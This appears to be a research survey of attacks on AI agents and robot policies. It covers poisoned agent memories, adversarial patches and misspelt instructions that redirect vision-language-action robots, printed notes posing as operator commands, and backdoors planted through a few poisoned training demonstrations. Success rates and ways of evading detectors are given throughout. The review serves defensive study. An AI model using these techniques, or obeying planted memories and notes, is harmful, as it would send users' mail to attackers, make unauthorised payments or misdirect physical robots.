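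The agents in these tests started with only four records in memory or none, and the attack was mixed in with 30 to 50 harmless requests. Two of the three agents stored every run. The third, a shopping agent, stored only runs that satisfied the user, but during the attack the user is the attacker, who can presumably approve a poisoned run.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that hides false records of successful work in a file such as a README, the introductory note that comes with a software project. An agent that reads the file saves the records as if they were its own experience, and later imitates them on similar tasks without any trigger. For the kitchen robot, the equivalent would be a record of a cup going into the bin, labelled as a successful way to put cups away.

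Attacking by email requires even less access, because anyone can send an email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents GhostWriter, an attack in which the attacker emails the victim and the victim's assistant saves the contents. The email might give a false new address for a colleague, so that the assistant later sends confidential mail there. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of injections and 60% of activations succeeded. Torres and colleagues point out that *MemoryGraft* tested its attack only on its own agent, so it is less clear how well that attack would work on agents in common use.

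### Memories that rewrite what they store

In newer memory systems, a language model picks out what seems important, rewrites it as short facts and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the older attacks AgentPoison and MINJA on three such systems, A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, each holding 2,000 honest entries. AgentPoison succeeded in at most 31% of cases and MINJA in at most 26%.

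AgentPoison fails mainly because its trigger is unrelated to the rest of the record. The memory system may drop the trigger as noise, store it in a separate entry or reword it, so a request containing the trigger no longer retrieves the harmful content. Gowda independently found that Mem0's rewriting reduced retrieval of AgentPoison's records to zero.

MemPoison gets around this by making the trigger look like a proper name, which language models tend to copy unchanged. A connecting sentence links the name to the false content, so both end up in the same entry. The attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of cases across the three systems, usually with one poisoned entry. Without the connecting sentence, Mem0 still stored about half of the poisoned texts, but no triggered request retrieved them and the attack never succeeded.

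The attacker can plant the text in a workspace where colleagues share one assistant, or in a web page that the victim's agent reads. MemPoison drops the assumption that a memory stores text word for word, but it still needs a trigger, because the name must appear in a later request.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which the same language model answers requests and decides what to remember. They presented harmful medical advice as the user's preference. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time with four of the seven models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. It had succeeded 88% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 in the earlier tests, where a separate system wrote the memories.

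Most of the difference arose at the storage stage. In Hermes, Claude stored the poison in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%, so more than half of the stored entries worked. A model can thus screen new entries much more strictly than those already in its memory. However, the advice in this test was openly harmful, and a model might more readily accept a false preference that looks harmless.

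### Competition from honest records

A poisoned record also has to outrank the harmless ones in retrieval. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's success on one hospital database dropped from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another hospital database it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping agent it hardly changed.

In Gowda's tests with 1,000 legitimate records in memory, the agent retrieved MINJA's poisoned records for only 14% of the victims' requests. That is still a serious risk for an agent in daily use. If each request had an independent 14% chance of retrieving them, the chance of at least one retrieval in 16 requests would be 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91%.

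A good trigger largely avoids this competition because it moves the request far from any legitimate records. MemPoison's single record ranked first for more than 95% of triggered requests, whether the memory held 1,000 legitimate records or 7,000. Filling a memory with legitimate records therefore helps against attacks that rely on ordinary similarity, but does little against an optimised trigger.

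MINJA's retrieval rate also depends on how varied the records are. It rose from 14% to 58% when Gowda repeated the test on a collection with less varied topics. A household robot's archive, with hundreds of runs involving the same cups and cupboards, might have little variety too.

### Retrieved but not always obeyed

Some web agents store screenshots along with text and search their memory by image. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attacks these agents with a small visual trigger on a web page. The trigger causes the agent to retrieve a poisoned screenshot. Links in the memory connect that screenshot to the attacker's goal and to an altered image that pushes the agent to prioritize the retrieved memory over the user's request.

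Zhang and colleagues tested 48 combinations of agent, model and goal. Overall success ranged from 22.52% to 99.15%. Retrieval exceeded 90% in all but one combination, so most of the variation came from obedience, the rate at which agents pursued a goal once it was retrieved. An agent running GPT-5.4 pursued a retrieved phishing goal in 88.24% of cases but an unauthorised payment in only 29.41%. In this study, overall success is retrieval multiplied by obedience, so for the payment, 97.30% times 29.41% gives the reported 28.62%.

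MemVenom adds images to the problem but doesn't make the attacker's access more realistic, because the attacker must insert the entries before the agent goes into service. Its evidence that poisoning doesn't harm performance on normal tasks is also weak. The agents completed only 12% to 47% of these tasks even before poisoning, and judging by the percentages, each figure seems to be based on only 17 tasks.

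*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less access and followed the result for longer. The benchmark contains 155 sequences of up to 60 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result, such as the contents of an email, and does nothing afterwards. The text might tell the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account. Each task starts with a fresh context, so the text can affect later tasks only through memory.

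The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on sequences from a single domain. A language model used as an optimiser had adapted the poisoned text to each system. "Retrieved" is the share of later tasks in which the memory system returned some of the poisoned text, and "obeyed" is the share of those tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Obeyed, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Affected before optimisation |
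|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

For Letta, 72.2% times 64.1% gives 46.3%. The storage rate isn't a factor in this product because the retrieval column already includes runs in which the system stored nothing.

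The attack fails at different stages in different systems. Graphiti stores almost everything, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often leave out the malicious instruction. Mem0 drops some of the poisoned content when it extracts facts. In Letta, optimisation raised the retrieval rate only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but raised the rate at which the agent followed the malicious instruction from 23.6% to 64.1%. A security test that counted only stored or retrieved records would have missed most of that change.

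How often an agent acts on poisoned records also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta retrieved the poisoned records in every later task, but the agent acted on them in only 15.1% of those tasks.

### How one record becomes several

When an agent obeys a poisoned record, its memory may store that run as a new experience, which creates another poisoned record. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the optimised text on A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included such a copy, and 13% contained only copies. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place.

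Tests that stop after one task can miss most of the harm. With A-MEM, the agent followed the optimised text immediately in 19% of runs, but at least once later in 71%. With Graphiti, the figures were 4% and 30%.

A longer history weakened the attack. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 earlier conversations before running sequences that mixed the four domains. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But the sequences averaged about 21 later tasks, and with Memora, the worst case, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs.

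### Checking a record before storing it

A poisoned record has to resemble the victim's requests, or the search will not retrieve it. Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, looks for this resemblance before the memory stores anything. It compares each candidate record with a list of recent requests and computes

score = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent request) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them).

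MEMSAD also computes this score for a set of records known to be honest. It rejects a candidate whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean of the honest scores. If that mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the limit is 0.46. A candidate with a highest similarity of 0.78 and an average similarity of 0.20 scores 0.49, so MEMSAD rejects it. If the recent requests were more varied and the average was 0.10, the same record would score 0.44 and MEMSAD would accept it.

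Gowda proves that an attacker who gradually shifts a record's vector to lower its highest similarity also lowers the record's rank in the search, so hiding the record weakens the attack. This holds exactly for the highest similarity, and Gowda proves a weaker version for the combined score. A further result guarantees that the method detects any record whose match to the victim's request exceeds that of every honest record by a large enough margin.

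These guarantees hold only if the victim's request is among the recent ones, the honest sample is representative, and nobody has manipulated the list of requests. They also don't cover a record with a narrow lead, which an attacker can aim for because a record only needs to rank among the top few for the agent to retrieve it.

In tests, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's records and 20% of those from InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction. With ordinary calibration, it caught none of AgentPoison's records. It caught all of them after calibration on triggered requests, which requires the defender to know the trigger. It raised no false alarms on honest records.

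Attackers can exploit the fact that text changes word by word, not gradually. Gowda replaced about four or five words per record with synonyms, and 80% to 100% of the poisoned records then escaped detection without losing their place in the search. Part of that result may reflect records that MEMSAD had already missed. If the calibration was the same, the synonyms made no difference for AgentPoison, because the detector had caught none of its records.

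Gowda reports perfect detection and no false alarms for a combination of defences, but the combination gives MEMSAD no weight and relies mostly on a hidden mark that the system adds to genuine records. If an agent automatically stores whatever it experiences, poisoned records can receive the mark too. Records of where a robot demonstration came from will have the same problem.

A detector may also wrongly flag honest records more often for a robot than for the assistant in Gowda's experiments, whose memory held a mixture of reminders, preferences and facts. If a kitchen robot puts cups away every day, its honest records closely resemble the requests it receives. A detector that treats close resemblance as suspicious could reject the most useful records.

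An alternative is to check the content, but this can miss attacks and flag harmless requests. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky in incoming requests. On one hospital database, it flagged 123 of MINJA's 135 attack requests, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it flagged no harmless requests but missed 82 of the 135 attack requests.

### How much of this applies to robots?

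None of these studies poisoned the memory of a physical robot. The closest case is Agent-Driver, a language-model planner that retrieves written experiences, which Chen and colleagues tested on driving data rather than in a car on the road. Agent-Driver retrieved only AgentPoison's records in 78% to 84% of cases, and the attack had its final effect in 55% to 60%.

MemVenom provides the best evidence on agents that search their memory by image. A pattern on a web page can make an agent retrieve a poisoned screenshot, and an object placed in front of a robot's camera might similarly make the robot retrieve a poisoned episode. However, the web pattern always appeared in a fixed part of the screen, while a robot's view of an object changes with distance, angle and light.

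The obedience rates are the hardest results to transfer to robots. GhostWriter and MemoryDojo store false facts or instructions as text, which a language model can flag as doubtful or refuse to follow. A policy that retrieves camera images and joint movements has no such text to evaluate, and RICL even copies part of the stored action directly into its output. However, an attacker could find it harder to get a record stored, since a robot's operator may add every episode by hand.

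A robot may also search its archive at every decision, whereas most of the software agents here search once per task. To redirect a whole movement, an attacker would need the robot to retrieve poisoned episodes repeatedly. If the robot had an independent 90% chance of retrieving them at each of ten decisions, it would retrieve them all ten times in about 35% of runs, and in the other runs it might fail without reaching the attacker's goal. The real chances are not independent because successive camera images look alike, so one close match could make the next more likely.

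## Attacks on vision-language-action models through images and instructions

An attacker who can't reach a robot's recordings or memory may still be able to put a sticker on a kitchen counter or change a word in an instruction. Most published attacks on VLAs change either the camera images or the instructions. Policies that follow demonstration prompts also turn camera images into vectors, so these attacks offer some evidence about how small changes to a recording might affect those policies.

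### How one altered input changes a whole run

A VLA divides each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a vector. It also turns the words of the instruction into vectors, and a large network uses all of these vectors to compute an action. A sticker in the camera's view changes the vectors for the squares it covers, and the network can spread that change to its representation of the whole scene.

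OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. It chooses each number from 256 bins. Neighbouring bins differ by about 0.007, so shifting a number by one bin has almost no physical effect. An attacker therefore has to cause a large error or one that persists.

A white-box attacker can use the model's weights to compute how each pixel should change to move the action in a given direction. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that maximises

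average over images o of distance(π(o + δ, c), π(o, c)),

where c is the instruction and o + δ is the image with the pattern added. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises

average over images o of distance(π(o + δ, c), a*),

where a* is the action the attacker wants. A patch can change any pixel within a small area, while a global perturbation changes every pixel slightly. A black-box attacker can try many inputs and watch the results, or use a transfer attack, which means computing the pattern on a different model and hoping that it works on the victim's.

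Both formulas average over a fixed set of images, but a robot's movements determine what it sees next. If the sticker shifts the kitchen robot's hand two centimetres to the left, the next image shows the hand there, and the robot chooses its next action from that position.

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a limit on how far such errors can grow. Let e_k be the gap between the attacked run and a reference run at decision k, and let m_k be the difference between the robot's action and the action the reference policy would take in the same situation. Then

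e_(k+1) ≤ α e_k + L m_k.

L limits how much a different action can change the scene, and α limits how fast an existing gap can grow. If α is 1, errors simply add up. If α is 1.1 and the run has 20 decisions, an error at the first decision can count about six times as much as the same error at the last (1.1¹⁹ ≈ 6.1). This is a worst case, and a policy that corrects its mistakes can do much better.

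The reference run can also be one in which the robot carries out the attacker's task. The bound then gives a condition for redirection, which is that the robot has to keep acting as that task requires in the situations it actually reaches, not just make one wrong movement at the start.

### Patches that make the robot fail

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) computed small, colourful patches to attack OpenVLA. UADA patches push each chosen number in the model's output towards the far end of its range. UPA patches turn the hand away from its intended direction. TMA patches force chosen numbers to zero, which can, for example, stop the hand moving along an axis.

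OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its LIBERO runs without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With a UADA patch aimed at the three hand movements, it failed all 2,000 runs. A TMA patch that suppressed the same movements also made it fail every time. Suppressing rotation about one axis made it fail in only 67.6% of runs, because many tasks don't need that rotation.

Wang and colleagues call TMA a targeted attack, but they measured it by how often the task failed. An attacker who stops the hand from moving sideways has chosen one feature of its motion but hasn't given the robot another task.

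They also tested a UADA patch on a physical UR10e arm with one fixed camera. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. Although they had trained the patch under random rotations and distortions to prepare it for physical use, its success rate fell from 100% in simulation, which suggests that simulation considerably overstates what a printed patch can do.

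These patches require access to all of the model's weights. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which needs only the encoders, the parts that turn images and words into vectors. EDPA makes the vectors of a patched image as different as possible from those of the clean image and disrupts how closely they match the words of the instruction, without aiming for any particular action.

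OpenVLA failed every LIBERO run under EDPA. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a wrist camera, failed less often, even though Xu and colleagues put a patch in both views. Averaged over the four suites, EDPA raised the failure rate from 2.8% to 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7% to 46.1% for π0. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on wrist-camera images helped π0 by making its encoder less dependent on how a robot arm looks from outside.

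They also propose a defence that retrains only the visual encoder. While EDPA keeps producing new patches, the encoder E learns to minimise

½ × |E(clean image) − E₀(clean image)|² + ½ × |E(patched image) − E₀(clean image)|²,

where E₀ is the original encoder. The first term preserves normal vision, and the second teaches the encoder to give a patched image the same vectors as a clean one.

The defence lowered OpenVLA's failure rate from 100% to 65.8% under EDPA, from 97.4% to 78.3% under UADA, and from 97.4% to 61.4% under UPA. The failure rate without an attack rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Random-noise patches became almost harmless, but on long tasks OpenVLA still failed in 91.2% of runs under EDPA, compared with 49.0% without a patch. The defence therefore offers little protection, and an adaptive attacker could compute new patches against the retrained encoder.

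### A stronger attack on π0 and π0.5

π0 doesn't choose its actions from bins. It starts with random numbers A and turns them into a short series of movements in ten steps:

A ← A + (1/10) × v(A, o).

In flow matching, the network v uses the observation o to estimate the direction from the current numbers to a good action. According to *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), models that use this method seemed robust mainly because earlier attacks ignored the steps from those numbers to the action.

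DRIFT looks for a patch that changes v as much as possible at the first step. The patch covers 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and sits over the gripper. Tae and Lee measure success as the share of tasks the robot normally completes but fails under attack. On π0, DRIFT scored 99.8%, compared with 13.2% for UADA with a patch of the same size and 25.3% for EDPA with a patch of four times the area. On π0.5, DRIFT needed the larger patch, with which it scored 99.3%.

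Attacking more steps made the patch weaker. A patch aimed at the first three steps scored 77.5%, and one aimed at the first five scored 79.7%. The pixel changes that disturb the first step partly counteract those that disturb the last steps, so optimising for several steps cancels some of the effect. Patches aimed only at the seventh step or later had almost no effect.

In the five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed after about four control steps instead of about 46, and on average it came no closer than 18 centimetres to the object. This is an untargeted attack. A simple monitor could probably catch a gripper that closes so early, but it would not catch an attack that makes the robot do a different task properly.

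The attack also has a sharp threshold. DRIFT scored no more than 8.2% when Tae and Lee let each pixel's colour change by at most 5% of its range, but 97% when they raised the limit to 10%. A developer who tested only the weaker version might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

A patch made for π0 scored 8.9% on π0.5, and one made for π0.5 scored 24.7% on π0. The attacker therefore needs the weights of the deployed model or of a very similar one. Anyone can download these weights if the robot runs an unmodified public checkpoint. All of these tests took place in simulation, with the patch pasted at the same position in every image.

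### A patch that imitates the robot's arm

Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both noticed that their patches resembled parts of a robot arm, although they had not optimized for this. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that looks like an arm can make it plan from the wrong position. Such a patch should also transfer better between models, because all VLAs have to locate the arm, however they produce actions.

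VLA-Hijack has two parts. The first weakens the image features of the real arm, especially where the model's attention is strongest. The second makes the patch's features resemble an arm by matching them alternately to words such as "claw" and to the visual features of the actual robot. Without the first part, the attack was barely better than earlier ones.

Fu and colleagues computed a patch on OpenVLA using photographs of real robots, then tested it in simulation on 12 other models (four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA). The average failure rate was 63.7% with the patch, 23.5% with a plain picture of an arm, and 13.0% without a patch. The plain picture caused more failures than every earlier attack in this test.

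Failure rates varied widely around this average. OpenVLA failed 99.8% of its runs and UniVLA 73.5%. CronusVLA failed only 17.8%, compared with 8.3% without a patch. The attack transferred best to close relatives of the model it was developed on.

The two teams also disagree about how well UADA transfers. Wang and colleagues report that a patch computed from real-robot data made OpenVLA fail 100% of its simulated runs. Fu and colleagues tested the same kind of attack and measured failure rates of 28% to 49% on OpenVLA. Differences in patch position or optimisation length might explain the gap. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also conclude that most existing patches fit one model too closely to work on unknown ones.

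### Redirecting a whole task

*AttackVLA* noted in late 2025 that targeted control over long sequences was still largely unexplored. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since given the clearest demonstration of such control through images. In its attack, TRACO, the user asks for one task and the robot completes another.

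One attack method is to record the robot doing the attacker's task, then compute a pattern that makes it produce the same actions when it receives the user's instruction. Ye and colleagues show that this often fails because the pattern slightly changes the robot's early movements. The robot then reaches positions that never occur in the recording, where the recorded actions may be wrong. In one example, three patterns matched the recorded actions more closely than TRACO's pattern did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

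TRACO updates the target actions as the robot's behaviour changes. It runs the robot with the current pattern and the user's instruction, and saves the situations the robot reaches. It then gives the same VLA clean images of those situations, along with the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting actions as new targets. It adjusts the pattern and runs the robot again.

TRACO also tracks where the attack gets stuck. It compares the gripper's path with a successful run of the attacker's task and finds the last point before the two differ by more than a set distance, which is 4 centimetres in LIBERO. It focuses training on that point but keeps training on earlier ones, because a change that fixes the placing movement may ruin the earlier grasp.

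For one model, fixed targets redirected the robot in 43.6% of runs. Refreshing the targets raised this to 58.4%, and adding progress tracking raised it to 89.2%.

Ye and colleagues tested five VLAs in LIBERO on five pairs of tasks. With small changes to every pixel, TRACO made the robot complete the attacker's task in 85.2% of runs in the room layouts used to compute those changes, and 75.9% in new layouts. The older method reached 46.9% and 43.2%. TRACO was less effective with patches covering about 3.5% of the image, succeeding in 50.6% of runs in new layouts, compared with 46.2% for the older method. For two of the five models, the older method's patches did better than TRACO's.

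An attacker needs access to the video feed to change every pixel, but a patch can be printed on a sheet of paper. Ye and colleagues put a printed patch on the wall behind a small SO-101 arm. The user told the arm to pick up a toy bee, while the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. The arm took the watch in eight of 15 trials, compared with four of 15 for the older method. With so few trials, the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance, but the eight successes show that a printed pattern can redirect a physical robot to another complete task.

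TRACO requires the model's weights and, on average, about 50 practice runs per pair of tasks. It can redirect the robot only to tasks the VLA can already do, because the VLA supplies the target actions. A more capable model therefore gives the attacker more tasks to choose from.

Some patterns depended heavily on the user's exact words. For InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, attack success in familiar layouts fell from 72.8% to 19.6% when the user paraphrased the instruction. Paraphrasing barely weakened the patterns that changed every pixel in LIBERO. Patches for InstructVLA also transferred poorly to a close variant of the model, succeeding at most 12% of the time.

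### Small changes to the instruction

A VLA normally reads the same instruction each time it chooses an action, so an altered word can influence the whole run without anything in the room looking unusual.

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, added strings of text to OpenVLA's instructions. They found the strings with an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to replace one token at a time. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, such a string could make OpenVLA keep producing a chosen low-level action over many steps as the images changed. But repeating one action doesn't complete a task such as putting a bowl on a plate, which takes a sequence of different actions.

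Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, attack the instruction without using the VLA's weights. They train a language model to edit instructions in two stages, first finding a place to change and then applying the edit. It can alter characters, replace words or add a clause. After each attempt, a simulated robot carries out the edited instruction, and the language model receives

reward = damage to the run − λ × visibility of the edit.

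Depending on the experiment, damage means a failed task, a longer run, or more violations such as collisions and excessive force. The visibility term counts changed characters and editing steps.

Across six VLAs that normally completed more than 90% of LIBERO tasks, SABER reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened runs by 55% and increased violations by 33%. It needed 54.7% fewer character edits than attacks that used GPT models. The attack is untargeted in this report's terms, because Wu and colleagues did not try to make the robot complete a different task.

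Puthumanaillam and colleagues limited the attacker to changes that leave the instruction looking normal. The edited text must stay readable and close to the original, and it may not mention the attacker's goal or tell the robot to ignore the original command. In their main example, adding one letter to the name of the destination made the robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. A similar attack on the kitchen robot would be a misspelling of "cupboard" that makes it put the cup in the bin.

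Their search resembles TRACO but changes text instead of pixels. It tries an edited instruction, saves the images the robot encounters, and records the actions the same VLA outputs for those images under the original instruction and under the attacker's. It ranks edits higher if they bring the actions closer to the attacker's task, and adds the new images to the set used to score later edits.

An episode was eligible only if the robot could complete both the user's task and the attacker's when asked directly. The attack counted as successful only if the robot failed the user's task and completed the attacker's. On nine VLAs in LIBERO, it succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of eligible episodes, typically with edits of two to five characters. π0.5 had the highest attack success rate, although it completed 94.2% of tasks with the normal instruction.

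The search works on one episode at a time, with the objects in fixed positions, and can try many edits until one succeeds. The 97.5% rate therefore measures how often the search finds a misspelling that works for a particular scene, not how often one misspelling still works when the objects move. Searching each episode separately probably also explains much of the difference from SABER, whose language model has to apply what it has learned to each new case.

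The team traced the effect inside π0.5 by replacing the internal signals for the misspelt destination with those for the correct word. The robot's first actions then no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference. They also tested the attack on a physical SO-100 arm, where success at the original task fell sharply.

Cleaning up the text before it reaches the model can make the attack succeed much less often. On one LIBERO suite, the attack succeeded against π0.5 in 95.1% of cases without cleaning, 58.3% with punctuation removed and 31.8% with spelling corrected. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks reduced the attack's success rate to 7.4%, while the robot kept 94.2% of its normal performance. The list is effective because it leaves the attacker very little text to control, but it also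 limits the robot to the tasks on it.

### Notes in the scene and attacks on sensors

An attacker can also put readable instructions in front of the camera. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, using vision-language models that plan what a robot arm should do. The models received photographs of a real table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and had to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. The researchers placed a printed note on the table to try to change the plan. No robot arm carried out the plans, so the results cover only the planning stage.

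The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A trial counted as a success if the plan contained the outcome the attacker wanted. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The 5,670 trials covered only 567 different combinations of model, photograph and command, because the study repeated each one ten times with the randomness turned down.

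Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the user's command explicitly stated a rule, but never when it stated none.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore split the success rate into two parts:

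P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, if it mentions the note).

GPT-4o mentioned the notes in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, so it did both in 26.9% of all trials. Gemini mentioned the notes more often, in 52.1% of trials, but complied in only 56.4% of those. Qwen mentioned them in 24.2% of trials and complied in 20.7% of those.

Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Asking the model to check its own plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1% and 2.9%. Covering all text in the photograph stopped every attack on all three models, but a robot that can't read text would struggle to find the right medicine bottle.

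Without a note or a patch, an attacker can still interfere with the sensor itself, for example by shining a laser into the camera or playing ultrasound that a microphone picks up as speech. *Phantom Menace* (2025) studies sensor attacks on VLAs and proposes adversarial training against them. Such training is likely to help most against distortions similar to those the developer simulates. If the interference happens while someone is recording a demonstration, the distortion stays in the file after the attacker has left.

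### What could carry over to a demonstration prompt

The table compares the main studies. "Failure" is the share of runs in which the robot failed the user's task, and "redirection" is the share in which it did what the attacker chose. A dash means the study did not aim for that outcome or no comparable figure is available.

| Study | Models | Access | Clean success | Failure under attack | Redirection | Physical robot |
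|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | All weights | 76.5% | Up to 100% | – | Yes, over 43% attack success |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 | Encoders | 75%, 97%, 85% | 100%, 65%, 46% | – | No |
| Tae and Lee | π0, π0.5 | All weights | 95.0%, 97.3% | Over 99% of tasks normally completed | – | No |
| Fu and colleagues | 12 models of three types | Weights of another model | 87.0% | 63.7% | – | No |
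| Ye and colleagues | Five VLAs | All weights | – | – | 75.9% (all pixels), 50.6% (patch), new layouts | Yes, 8 of 15 redirected |
| Wu and colleagues | Six VLAs | Trial runs | Over 90% | Success reduced by 20.6% | – | No |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Nine VLAs | Queries and trial runs | 75.1–97.1% | 84.4–98.4% | 82.8–97.5%, searched per scene | Yes |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Three planners | None; printed notes | – | – | 5.0–29.4% (plans) | Photographs only |

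None of these attacks altered a demonstration prompt, but some of their mechanisms could work against one. Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP), for example, uses the recorded images to find its place in a demonstration. A patch like EDPA's could interfere with this, and if it lay on the counter while the owner was recording, it would appear in every frame. The recorded movements would still be correct, so the policy would be more likely to lose its place and fail than to complete the attacker's task.

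Altering one frame of the recording would usually do much less than a patch in the live view, which affects every decision while it is visible. BPP reads about one image per second, so if a camera records 30 frames per second, an attacker who altered a random frame would have about a one in 30 chance of changing anything. Even if BPP read that frame, the change would affect only one chunk of the recording, and the unaltered chunks could bring the robot back to the intended task.

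An altered frame could do more damage at a critical moment, such as just after the kitchen robot lifts the cup, but the attacker would also have to change the recorded movements or overcome their influence.

An altered recording is more like an altered instruction than like a patch in one respect, because the recording and the instruction are both fixed before the run starts and the policy uses both at every decision. The bound on growing errors also doesn't depend on the altered input being text. If a changed recording keeps the robot's actions close enough to those the attacker's task requires in every situation the robot reaches, the robot will end up close to the attacker's goal. An attacker could search for such a recording the way Ye and colleagues search for image patterns, by running the robot, updating the target actions and adjusting the pixels.

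Altering the video this way would take much more work than replacing the file with an ordinary demonstration of another task. It would mainly be useful if the owner watched recordings before using them, because the altered video could still appear to show a cup going into a cupboard. The strongest defence against altered instructions replaces each instruction with one from a list of approved tasks. That would be hard to apply here because people record demonstrations largely to teach robots tasks that aren't on any list.

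## Poisoned demonstrations in training data

Poisoned training recordings change a robot's weights, unlike swapped recordings and printed patches. They can plant a backdoor like the one that makes the kitchen robot throw away only cups with a red sticker.

### How a few recordings plant a trigger

If an attacker has poisoned a share ρ of the recordings, behavioural cloning minimises

(1 − ρ) × error on clean recordings + ρ × error on poisoned recordings.

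Suppose the cup goes in the bin in one training recording out of every hundred and in the cupboard in the rest, and the network predicts 0 for the cupboard and 1 for the bin. If the poisoned recording looks like the others, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.01, which is practically the cupboard. If the cup in the poisoned recording has a red sticker, the network can match every recording exactly by outputting 1 when the sticker is visible and 0 otherwise. The clean recordings don't offset the poisoned one, because none of them shows a cup with a sticker. The robot still puts plain cups in the cupboard, because that is where they go in every recording that shows one.

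In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) called this a shortcut and tested it on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They altered five recordings, 10% of the training set. In each, they placed a common workshop object at the edge of the camera's view and changed one segment of the movement so that the arm let go of an item while lifting it. Across two tasks, the attack worked in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs with the object present, and the arms completed 8 to 10 of every 10 runs normally when the object was absent.

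The trigger can also be something already in the room, so an owner could activate the backdoor by accident. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an open drawer, an uncapped marker and a watch on a person in the background as triggers.

Someone who watched every recording might notice a cup going into the bin. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* therefore studies clean-label attacks, in which the recorded actions stay correct. An attacker can show the trigger only when the demonstrator is already doing what the attacker wants. For the kitchen robot, the red sticker would appear only in recordings of rubbish going into the bin.

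### Three recordings and a trigger word

A few poisoned recordings in the training data can be enough to disable a robot. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained smolVLA, a small open VLA, on 320 recordings of a low-cost arm putting a Lego brick on a black square. They made poisoned episodes from existing ones by adding an unusual word to the start of the instruction and replacing every action with one fixed arm position. With three of these episodes in the training set, the robot failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the word. Without the word, it completed about half of its trials, as did a robot trained only on clean data. The attack also worked when the word was in the middle or at the end of the instruction.

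The word itself caused part of the drop. It reduced the clean model's success from about 50% to 27.8%, probably because the word did not appear in its training data. One poisoned episode reduced success to 6.7%, although the predicted movements stayed close to normal, and three episodes reduced it to zero. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the number of episodes needed could differ in another training run.

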